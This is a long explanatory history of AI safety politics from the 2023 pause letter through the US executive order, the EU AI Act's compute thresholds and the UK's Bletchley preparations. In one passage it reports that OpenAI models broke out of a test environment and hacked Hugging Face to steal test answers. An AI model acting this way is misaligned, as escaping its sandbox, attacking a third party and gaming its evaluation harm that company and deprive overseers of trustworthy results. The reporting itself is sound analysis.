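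FLI replied that it was also concerned about these harms and that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". Hendrycks said much the same when critics repeated the objection in May. The two concerns are logically compatible, but ministers have limited time and funders have limited money, so one subject can still crowd out another. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports disagreement over whether this happens, but also finds that people on both sides support many of the same policies. FLI's proposals included audits, liability and watermarks, which would help people refused a loan by a biased program or defamed by a fake video. The critics therefore had a better case against FLI's language than against most of its proposals.

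Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to disagreement over how likely anyone is to build autonomous systems that people cannot control. Those who consider it likely think that working on bias alone is futile when a much larger disaster may be coming. Those who consider the chance negligible see a wealthy and rather uniform group worrying about the only kind of AI disaster that would affect people like themselves. There was also personal resentment. Hinton had left Google by choice and to worldwide attention, unlike Gebru, and when CNN asked him about her warnings, he said that her concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own.

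LeCun and Andrew Ng objected that the danger was implausible. In an online discussion on 7 April, they argued that governments should regulate products but not research, and LeCun compared the pause to a fifteenth-century ban on the printing press. After the May statement, he wrote that it was premature to discuss how to make superhuman AI safe before anyone had a design for an AI as clever as a dog. Ng said that he struggled to see how AI could cause extinction and thought it more likely to help prevent it, for example by helping to fight the next pandemic. This objection was easy to make because the statement was a single sentence, with no room to explain how the disaster would happen.

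An older version of the argument, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss, is that AI can destroy humanity only if a long chain of things goes wrong, and that breaking any link prevents the disaster. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which FLI also cited, shows what happens when someone estimates each link. Its author, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, considered the period up to 2070. He put the chance that people will be able to build AI systems that plan and act with great skill at 65%. He then estimated the chance of each further step, assuming that the earlier ones had happened: that people will have strong incentives to build such systems (80%), that safe ones will be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones (40%), that some will seek power in harmful ways (65%), that they will permanently disempower humanity (40%), and that this will be an existential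 catastrophe (95%):

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

A 5% chance of the end of human control is far too high for comfort, even though the sceptics are right that a chain of plausible steps can lead to a fairly unlikely conclusion. Carlsmith soon raised his estimate to more than 10%. But nobody can check the probabilities assigned to each step. Someone who thinks each of the six steps is half as likely as Carlsmith first did gets less than one in a thousand instead of 5%, because halving all six probabilities divides the result by 64.

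Some critics also suspected that the companies wanted regulation because it would hurt their competitors. Altman had told a Senate hearing on 16 May that the government should license the most powerful models, and a company with lawyers and billions of dollars can obtain a licence more easily than a start-up. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) raised the possibility that the May statement was a marketing ploy. That October, Ng said some large companies were spreading fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with free, open-source AI. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulators.

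Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could give these warnings, which weakens the charge that they served corporate interests. Bengio and Russell were not selling chatbots either. OpenAI had also proposed exempting smaller companies and open-source projects from licensing if their models fell below a certain level of capability, though a small rival would lose the exemption once its models passed that level. The critics had commercial interests as well, since Ng invested in AI start-ups and Meta was giving its models away. The charge is most convincing against licensing, which could shut out competitors, and much weaker against the May statement, which proposed no rule.

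### What officials did with the statements

No pause followed. On 10 May Google announced that it was already training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, and Musk launched xAI publicly in July. But officials began to quote both texts almost immediately:

| Date in 2023 | Who | Where | Use of the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | UNESCO | Appeal to its member states | Cited the call for a pause and urged governments to apply its own 2021 recommendation |
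| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act | Open letter | Shared some of the pause letter's concerns, rejected its "more alarmist" claims and asked for a world summit |
| 16 May | Senator Josh Hawley | Senate hearing | Asked witnesses about a six-month pause |
| 12 June | António Guterres, UN Secretary-General | Press conference in New York | Said that AI's own developers had declared it a threat on a par with nuclear war |
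| 13 September | Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission | Annual address to the European Parliament | Read out the May statement |
| 26 October | Rishi Sunak, British prime minister | Speech at the Royal Society | Quoted the May statement |

UNESCO staff used a letter about losing control of civilization to promote the agency's own recommendation on AI, which does not mention extinction or superintelligence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated a claim from the Center for AI Safety's headline that was stronger than the statement the experts had signed.

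A quotation also doesn't show that a statement changed someone's mind. Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the May statement, and politicians tend to quote experts who support what they already plan to do. Still, the statement made such experts much easier to quote. In 2021 a minister who mentioned extinction had to add that it might sound like science fiction, but by the autumn of 2023 von der Leyen could read out one sentence and point to its signatories.

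### From a pause to the means of pausing

FLI launched the next public statement on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It asked for much more than the earlier ones, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Hinton, who had declined to sign the pause letter, signed this statement, as did Bengio and Russell. Signatories from well outside the field included Prince Harry, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter later reported over 50,000 signatories.

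Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). That is a generous reading of a text that calls for a "prohibition". A company can meet a safety requirement by itself, but it cannot produce the scientific consensus needed to lift the prohibition, and the signatories did not say who would decide when that consensus existed. The prohibition would never end if scientists stayed as divided as Hinton and LeCun.

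On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight, and called for a coordinated slowdown or temporary pause, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Amodei and colleagues had described this kind of reward hacking in 2016, using the milder example of a robot that closes its eyes to a mess. The incident made LeCun's advice to wait for a design look less prudent, though it did not show that AI could destroy humanity.

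A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. A copy of the first day's list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The total soon reached 1,224. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. A rough count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi) puts the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

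| Statement | What the signatories asked for | Who would have to act | Leaders of the main companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI laboratories, or governments if they refused | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not sign |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Nobody named | All three signed |
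| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public support | Nobody named | None of the three signed |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible | The American government, with other countries | Amodei signed; OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

In 2023 FLI had asked for a verifiable pause without saying how anyone would verify it. The employees asked for the means to verify a pause, leaving the pause itself for later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose every company would rather they all slow down than all race. Each still does better by racing, because it takes the lead if the others slow down and avoids falling behind if they race. So they all race and get the result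 they like less. A company's promise to slow down does not help unless the others can check that it is keeping it. Inspections and penalties would change these incentives, but a company cannot impose either on its rivals.

The puzzle does not describe the companies perfectly, since Altman said that OpenAI had paused training of its own accord because of the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI was responding to an accident, and a company can pause to fix a problem without agreeing to fall behind its competitors.

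Nate Soares, who had signed the pause letter, called the employees' new letter "decent by the standards of 2024" but complained that its cautious wording played down the signatories' concerns. He thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean the recent break-in, while many signatories had in mind machines that could replace humanity. thezvi, who supported the letter, agreed that it was ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because fewer people would have signed a plainer letter.

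Meta's position was the most confused. None of its leaders had signed the extinction statement in 2023, but its new chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued on the day it appeared that the way to stop a few companies and governments from controlling the future was to give everyone a "personal superintelligence".

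## From voluntary promises to legal rules: the United States and the European Union, 2023

The United States and the European Union had both begun writing rules for AI before ChatGPT appeared, but had not designed them for a program that could write an essay, a poem or a phishing email on request, so in 2023 they had to adapt. The White House moved from voluntary guidance to a presidential order in about nine months, and EU negotiators added a new category to a law they had been debating for more than two years. Both settled on a *compute threshold*, the amount of computation used in training above which a model's developer has extra legal duties.

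### Guidance and a meeting

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American agency for measurement and technical standards, published its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023. Congress had asked for it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, well before generative AI made headlines (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NIST Releases Final Risk Management Framework for Developing Trustworthy AI*, 2023). NIST developed the framework with companies and public bodies over 18 months, and its use is voluntary.

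The framework divides the management of AI risk into four functions. An organisation should *govern* (decide who is responsible), *map* (work out where a system will operate and whom it could hurt), *measure* (test it) and *manage* (act on the results). A bank can apply this to a loan program and a laboratory to a chatbot, but only because NIST set no limits or pass marks. NIST did, however, advise organisations to stop developing and using a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage them. This advice came two months before FLI's pause letter and attracted far less attention, and NIST left each organisation to judge whether a risk was catastrophic.

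On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met Altman, Dario Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. President Biden dropped in to tell them that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. According to the White House (2023), they discussed openness about AI systems, ways to test them, and protection against attackers. The national security adviser and the president's chief economic and domestic advisers also attended, whereas in 2016 the president's science office had mainly handled AI.

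Harris told companies in *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety of their products. The legal responsibility was the weakest of the three, because no American law dealt specifically with the safety of AI models. The meeting's list of participants included no independent researchers or civil rights groups. Harris met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders separately in July.

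### Licences for AI

Twelve days after the White House meeting, Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the AI companies. Senator Lindsey Graham said that nobody can simply decide to build a nuclear power plant, and asked whether AI tools should need a licence too. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

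Another senator asked each witness what they would do if they were "queen or king for a day". Altman wanted a new agency to license any work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences when necessary. The agency would set tests that a model had to pass before release, including tests of whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Marcus wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one for new medicines. Montgomery preferred to leave the work to existing regulators and to govern the uses of AI instead of the technology. She thought the EU's draft law got this right. The law firm Pillsbury noted at the time that senators from both parties supported a new agency.

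Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any such law would have to define what it covered. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold based on the amount of computation, which might have to go up or down as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capabilities, which he considered harder to write but more accurate. When pressed for examples, he suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or to help create new biological agents.

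In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked for "licensing or registration requirements". A licensing body can refuse permission, while a register only records who is doing what. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published an outline for a licensing law, but Congress never voted on it. The president could not create a licensing agency without Congress, so he was left with something closer to registration.

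### The companies' promises

Before the order came a set of promises. On 21 July Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, which the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) summarises. The companies would:

- test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks;
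- share information about risks with one another, governments and researchers;
- protect unreleased model weights against theft;
- make it easy for outsiders to report weaknesses;
- develop watermarks or other ways of showing that AI produced something;
- publish what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are inappropriate;
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other social risks;
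- use AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The last of these requires little sacrifice from an AI company. OpenAI had already done some of the rest. Before releasing GPT-4, it paid outside experts to look for dangers in the model and spent over six months on testing. The full text also limited several promises to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4. Nobody was responsible for checking that the companies kept their promises. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for deceiving its customers, but it would struggle to prove that a company had failed to "prioritise" something.

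The commitments mattered mainly for their vocabulary. The companies agreed to test for dangers including a model's ability to copy itself, which until then had worried mainly AI safety researchers. American officials discussed the text with 20 other governments, and parts of it later appeared in European law. Eight more companies joined on 12 September, when the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the promises as a "bridge to government action".

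### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order on 30 October. An executive order can only direct federal agencies in using powers that Congress has already given them, and the next president can revoke it without Congress. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and that it had added to his concerns about AI.

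Most of the long order concerns other matters, including discrimination, privacy, jobs, fraud and the government's own use of AI. The part that owes most to AI safety applies to what officials called a *dual-use foundation model*. The Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines this as a model with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performs very well, or could easily be changed to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition gives three examples:

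- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting software weaknesses in a wide range of targets;
- evading "human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last of these put Bostrom's worry about a machine that hides its aims into an American legal definition. A model could meet the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

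The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from any company developing such a model or intending to. The company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model's weights, and explain how it protected the training and the weights from attackers. It also had to hand over the results of *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, the company had to report any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real events, and self-replication. A new AI safety institute within NIST took on much of the technical work. Politico reported that RAND contributed to the reporting requirements.

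Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could direct industry to make what the armed forces needed. Presidents have since used it to obtain ventilators and infant formula. Biden relied on another power in the act, which lets the government collect information from companies about industries that matter to national defence.

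Business groups and Republicans in Congress objected that President Biden's executive order used the Defense Production Act, a law about wartime supply, to regulate software. The objection had some merit, because asking for test results on each new model looks more like supervising a product than surveying an industry. But a government has an obvious defence interest in knowing who owns a program that could help someone build a biological weapon. No court ruled on the question while the order was in force.

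The secretary was supposed to work out which models and computers the duty covered. In the meantime the order set three limits:

| What a company had to report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model of any kind | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A cluster of linked computers in one data centre | Able in theory to perform 10²⁰ operations a second |

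A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about 12 days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs reach perhaps a third of the theoretical speed, so a company would need about five weeks. Officials could therefore learn of a computer big enough to train a reportable model before anyone used it to train one.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because models trained on DNA or protein sequences are much smaller than chatbots but might help someone design a pathogen. In 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale reported training ESM3, a protein-design model, with about 10²⁴ operations, which is ten times the biological threshold and a hundredth of the general one.

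The order did not allow anyone to block a model's release. If a company had reported that its new system could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the reporting duty would not have given the Department of Commerce power to stop the release. The order fell far short of what Altman had proposed in May, but it was the first time the American government had required AI companies to report on such dangers.

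### A product-safety law meets ChatGPT

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed its AI Act on 21 April 2021. It modelled the proposal on EU law for products such as lifts and medical devices, whose makers must check that they meet certain requirements before selling them. The Commission sorted AI systems by what they were for. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe four levels of risk:

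| Level of risk | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Scoring citizens on their social behavior | Ban |
| High | Software that selects job applicants or judges who can have a loan | Checks, documentation and human oversight |
| Limited | A chatbot | People must know that they are dealing with a machine |
| Minimal | A spam filter | No new duties |

Most of the law concerned the high-risk uses. Civil society groups and some academics thought product safety was the wrong model, because it is easier to test whether a lift will fall than whether a program violates someone's rights. But the approach let legislators regulate AI without predicting which techniques would succeed.

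The 2021 proposal required every system to have an intended purpose. A language model can help to select job applicants, write love letters or explain tax law, and its developer may not know which use a customer intends. Suppose a small company builds a recruitment tool on top of a large model. The proposal classed recruitment tools as high-risk, so the small company would have to show that the data behind the tool were suitable and that it worked reliably. But only the large model's developer knows what data it used and can retrain the model, so the duties would fall on the company less able to carry them out.

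The Commission had written nothing specific about general-purpose AI, and people began asking for rules on it that August. An EU law needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit and take six-month turns as chair. Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, added an article that covered general-purpose AI only when someone sold or used it for a regulated purpose, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* France became chair in January 2022 and took a different approach. Agence Europe reported that by May, national officials were discussing a French text that defined general-purpose systems and included open-source ones.

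EU governments agreed their position on the AI Act in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. They wanted general-purpose systems to meet requirements much like those for high-risk uses. A provider could have avoided most of these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its terms of service, as long as it did so in good faith.

Parliament voted in June 2023, after ChatGPT's success, and went further. It introduced duties that would apply to "foundation models", the large models on which companies build other products, regardless of what those products were for. Developers would have to assess risks, document their data, save energy, and achieve suitable levels of safety, cybersecurity and "corrigibility". The last term came from AI safety, where "Corrigibility", a paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others, had dealt with machines that do not resist correction or shutdown.

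### Lobbying and a deadlock

OpenAI lobbied on the law well before Parliament voted. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had told EU officials the previous year that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself. In May 2023 Altman asked Congress to require licences for powerful models. He also said that month that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the law, but withdrew the remark within days. His request to Congress was compatible with the company's position on GPT-3, which was far less capable than the models he wanted to license. But the EU was much closer to imposing its rules than Congress was to requiring licences.

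The most effective opposition came from Europe. Mistral, a French start-up founded in April 2023, wanted the EU to regulate applications, not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised the company and owned shares in it. The German company Aleph Alpha made similar arguments. Both companies said that heavy regulatory obligations would burden young European companies and leave the market to American ones.

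On the other side, FLI argued during the final negotiations that the rules for general-purpose AI should include foundation models and generative AI. FLI was concerned about the most powerful models, but the recruitment company in the earlier example would have had a commercial reason to agree.

Spain, chairing the Council in late 2023, proposed a compromise with stricter rules only for "high-impact" foundation models, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Parliament supported the idea. According to Bareis (2023), the talks broke down on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept tighter rules for these models. France wanted "regulated self-regulation" instead, and Germany and Italy backed it in an unofficial paper, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*.

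A week later OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and the company took him back within five days. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the affair showed that Europe could not rely on voluntary agreements with visionary leaders. Mistral's case also looked weaker after February 2024, when the company, which had asked for protection from American dominance, announced a partnership with Microsoft.

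### The December agreement

Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December after three days of "marathon" talks (Council of the EU, *Artificial intelligence act*, 2023). Parliament approved the final text by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024, and the governments approved it in May.

The text drops the term "foundation model" and sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Every developer must document its model, give the companies that build on it the information they need, respect copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties, which suited Mistral. Developers of models with *systemic risk* must also test them, including by deliberately attacking them; assess and reduce the risks they pose to the EU as a whole; protect them from theft; and report serious incidents.

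Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can change this threshold, and it can also designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were making such models.

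The law's recitals, which explain its articles but are not legally binding, give examples of systemic risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They brought alignment into European law, though without the term "corrigibility". Part of the list closely follows the promises that seven companies made at the White House in July. The wording reached the EU through a code of conduct that the G7 countries adopted in October. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* mentions the EU's support for that code.

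| | Executive Order 14110 | EU rules on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | 10²⁵ operations |
| What the developer must do | Report plans, security and test results | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report incidents |
| Who can change the threshold | The Secretary of Commerce | The Commission |
| Who can abolish the rules | Any later president | Parliament and the Council, by passing another law |

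### Counting operations

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate the computation used to train it. A model reads its training text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations (one multiplication and one addition) when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more when the program works out how to adjust the parameters. So

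training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta published both numbers for Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

Llama 3.1 is well above the European threshold, but it used less than half the computation needed to reach the American one.

OpenAI has not published these numbers for GPT-4, so outsiders have to start from the hardware. Unconfirmed leaks describe about 25,000 Nvidia chips, each capable of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, running for around 95 days (8.2 million seconds) at about 34% of full speed:

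25,000 × (3.12 × 10¹⁴) × 0.34 × (8.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵

This is close to the estimate of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computation behind AI models. Epoch's figure for Grok-3, which Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, is over 20 times larger:

| Model | Training operations | Compared with 10²⁵ (EU) | Compared with 10²⁶ (US order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | About 3 × 10²³ | 3% | 0.3% |
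| GPT-4, 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Twice the threshold | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | About 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Nearly 4 times | 38% |
| Grok-3, 2025 | About 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 46 times | 4.6 times |

When Biden signed the order, no publicly known model had been trained with as many as 10²⁶ operations, so his threshold was just above what existing models had used. The Europeans set theirs ten times lower, low enough to cover GPT-4. Developers went from the lower threshold to the higher one in about two years.

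### Is computation a measure of danger?

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that the relationship between computation and risk was uncertain and changing quickly, and that thresholds of this kind were likely to fail. One reason is that programmers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Epoch has estimated that the amount language models need halves about every eight months. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a company could match it with 2.5 × 10²⁴, a quarter of the European threshold.

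Something like this happened in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model. Only about 37 billion of its parameters are active for any one token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

On many tests V3 did as well as the leading American models of the time, though it used only a third of the computation that European legislators had taken as a sign of high capability. The law firm Pinsent Masons was among those asking what this meant for the threshold.

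LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) adds two further difficulties. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, so the small model acquires some of the large one's skill with little computation. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at reasoning for a modest amount of extra computation. Such models also improve when they spend longer on each question, but a count of training computation leaves out this later work. A user can extend a model's abilities further by connecting it to other software.

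Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of GovAI gave the fullest reply in 2024. They accepted that computation is a crude proxy for danger, and recommended using it only as a first filter to select models for closer examination. A developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model yet whose capabilities could be tested. The EU's legislators relied on this point, reasoning that training takes so much planning that a company will know in advance that it will exceed the threshold. The calculation is also cheap, and the threshold leaves out university laboratories and most small companies because large amounts of computation cost tens of millions of dollars.

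European law also allows exceptions to the computation threshold. The Commission can designate a model below it as a systemic risk, and a developer above it can try to show that its model poses no such risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Operations used to generate synthetic training data count towards the threshold, so the total includes part of the computation used in distillation. However, to designate a model below the threshold, officials must be able to recognise the danger themselves, and LexisNexis described the Commission as under-resourced.

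Computation is therefore defensible as a filter, and Altman's preferred alternative, a list of dangerous capabilities, would still need a way to determine whom to test. The harder problem is how to update the threshold. To catch only the most advanced models of the day, legislators should raise it as companies build bigger ones. By June 2025 Epoch had already counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵. But to catch every model that could help someone make a biological weapon, they should lower it, because that ability takes less computation to produce each year. The EU's rules have both aims, which no single threshold can serve for long.

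### What became of the rules

The American reporting requirement was short-lived. In January 2024 the Biden administration said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the leading developers. That September the Department of Commerce proposed a permanent rule but never completed it. Donald Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the executive order, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the U.S. Code. Three days later, in a second order, he told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the first (Federal Register, 2025).

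Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, two years after asking for a licensing agency, and advised senators to "keep doing the things that have worked for so long" (Fortune, 2025).

The order's computing threshold remained in use after the order was revoked. In 2024 California's legislature passed a safety bill for models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller and more specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law that uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and requires the biggest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He may have changed his mind about computation, but more likely he accepted an imperfect threshold because the new law attached lighter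 requirements to it.

The US federal government later returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and quotes Trump calling the accord "morally binding", though no court can enforce it. All except xAI had already signed the 2023 commitments. An outside auditor could learn more than the independent testers of 2023, who saw what the companies chose to show them, but only if the companies give it real access.

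The European rules have lasted better. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, examine a model, order the developer to withdraw it from the market, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

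The Commission had started with the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and lending software, and most of these were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This order seems to support the critics who feared in 2023 that talk of extinction would crowd out present harms, since the rules for the most powerful models are in force before those for recruitment software. But the Commission said it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready and businesses had asked for simpler rules.

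## The Bletchley summit and the AI safety institutes, 2023

While the EU was writing rules for large AI models, the British government did not plan to pass an AI law. On 29 March 2023 it published a white paper, a policy statement for consultation, in which ministers promised to regulate "the use of AI rather than the technology itself". Existing regulators would apply five broad principles in their own fields, so the medicines regulator would deal with diagnostic software and the financial regulator with programs that approve loans. Ministers thought it "premature" to make rules for foundation models, because doing so might stifle innovation.

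Seven months later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction statement in a speech but still did not propose a law. By then he had a £100 million team studying the dangers of advanced AI, and he had invited other governments, including China's, to a summit on the subject.

### Seven months in Westminster

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman trace this change in detail in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). They wrote for GovAI, the Oxford offshoot that studies AI governance, and favour a regulator for the most advanced AI, so they are well informed but not neutral. The white paper left much the same gap as the EU's first proposal, because a general-purpose chatbot does not fall within any one regulator's field. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords inquiry, predicted "a complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator".

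In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter, published an essay in the Financial Times warning against the race to build what he called "God-like AI". He wrote that "we are not powerless to slow down this race". Later that month ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the team that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. The money was at first largely meant to help Britain catch up in AI, by building "sovereign capabilities" and spreading the use of reliable models. In June the government made Hogarth the taskforce's chair and shifted its focus to safety, and by September it had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

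Between those two decisions, on 24 May, Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. The official account lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the three men also argued that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. In 2018 the Lords committee had suggested a summit, but nobody had organised one. Two weeks after the meeting, Sunak announced that Britain would hold a summit, and said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

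In his speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak said that the only people testing the most advanced models were the companies that built them, and that the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework". He also told people not to lose sleep over extinction. He refused to "rush to regulate", asking how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against requiring companies to tell the government what they are building, which would have helped officials to understand the technology. President Biden imposed such a requirement four days later.

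In *Generative AI, generating crisis*, Cheung (2025), a doctoral researcher at the University of Edinburgh, examines why the British government changed its approach to AI. Her analysis focuses on ideas, on the premise that how politicians describe a problem affects which responses seem reasonable to them. They are likely to favour investment and light rules for something they describe as an opportunity, and protection from something they describe as a threat. Cheung concludes that Britain changed its approach in response to a widespread sense of crisis after ChatGPT, when people presented AI as a threat to the interests of humanity as a whole. She describes the ability to set the agenda for digital policy as a distinct form of power, which can reduce or worsen the harm technology does.

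The taskforce fits her account well, because the government kept the budget and changed its purpose within two months. The lack of any new duty for companies fits less well. The sense of threat changed what the government studied and discussed with other countries, but it hardly changed what British law required. It is also hard to separate the fear from other motives in an analysis of ideas. Sunak led a country that had recently left the EU and was looking for an international role, and he might have found a summit attractive even if he thought the danger remote.

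Cheung is also concerned with who gets to define the public interest. In the essay *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest*, Cheung (2024) argued that governments should say whom they mean by "the public" before they regulate in its name. She had in mind losses less dramatic than extinction, such as newspapers replacing editors with software or people spending more time talking to programs that imitate people.

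### The guest list

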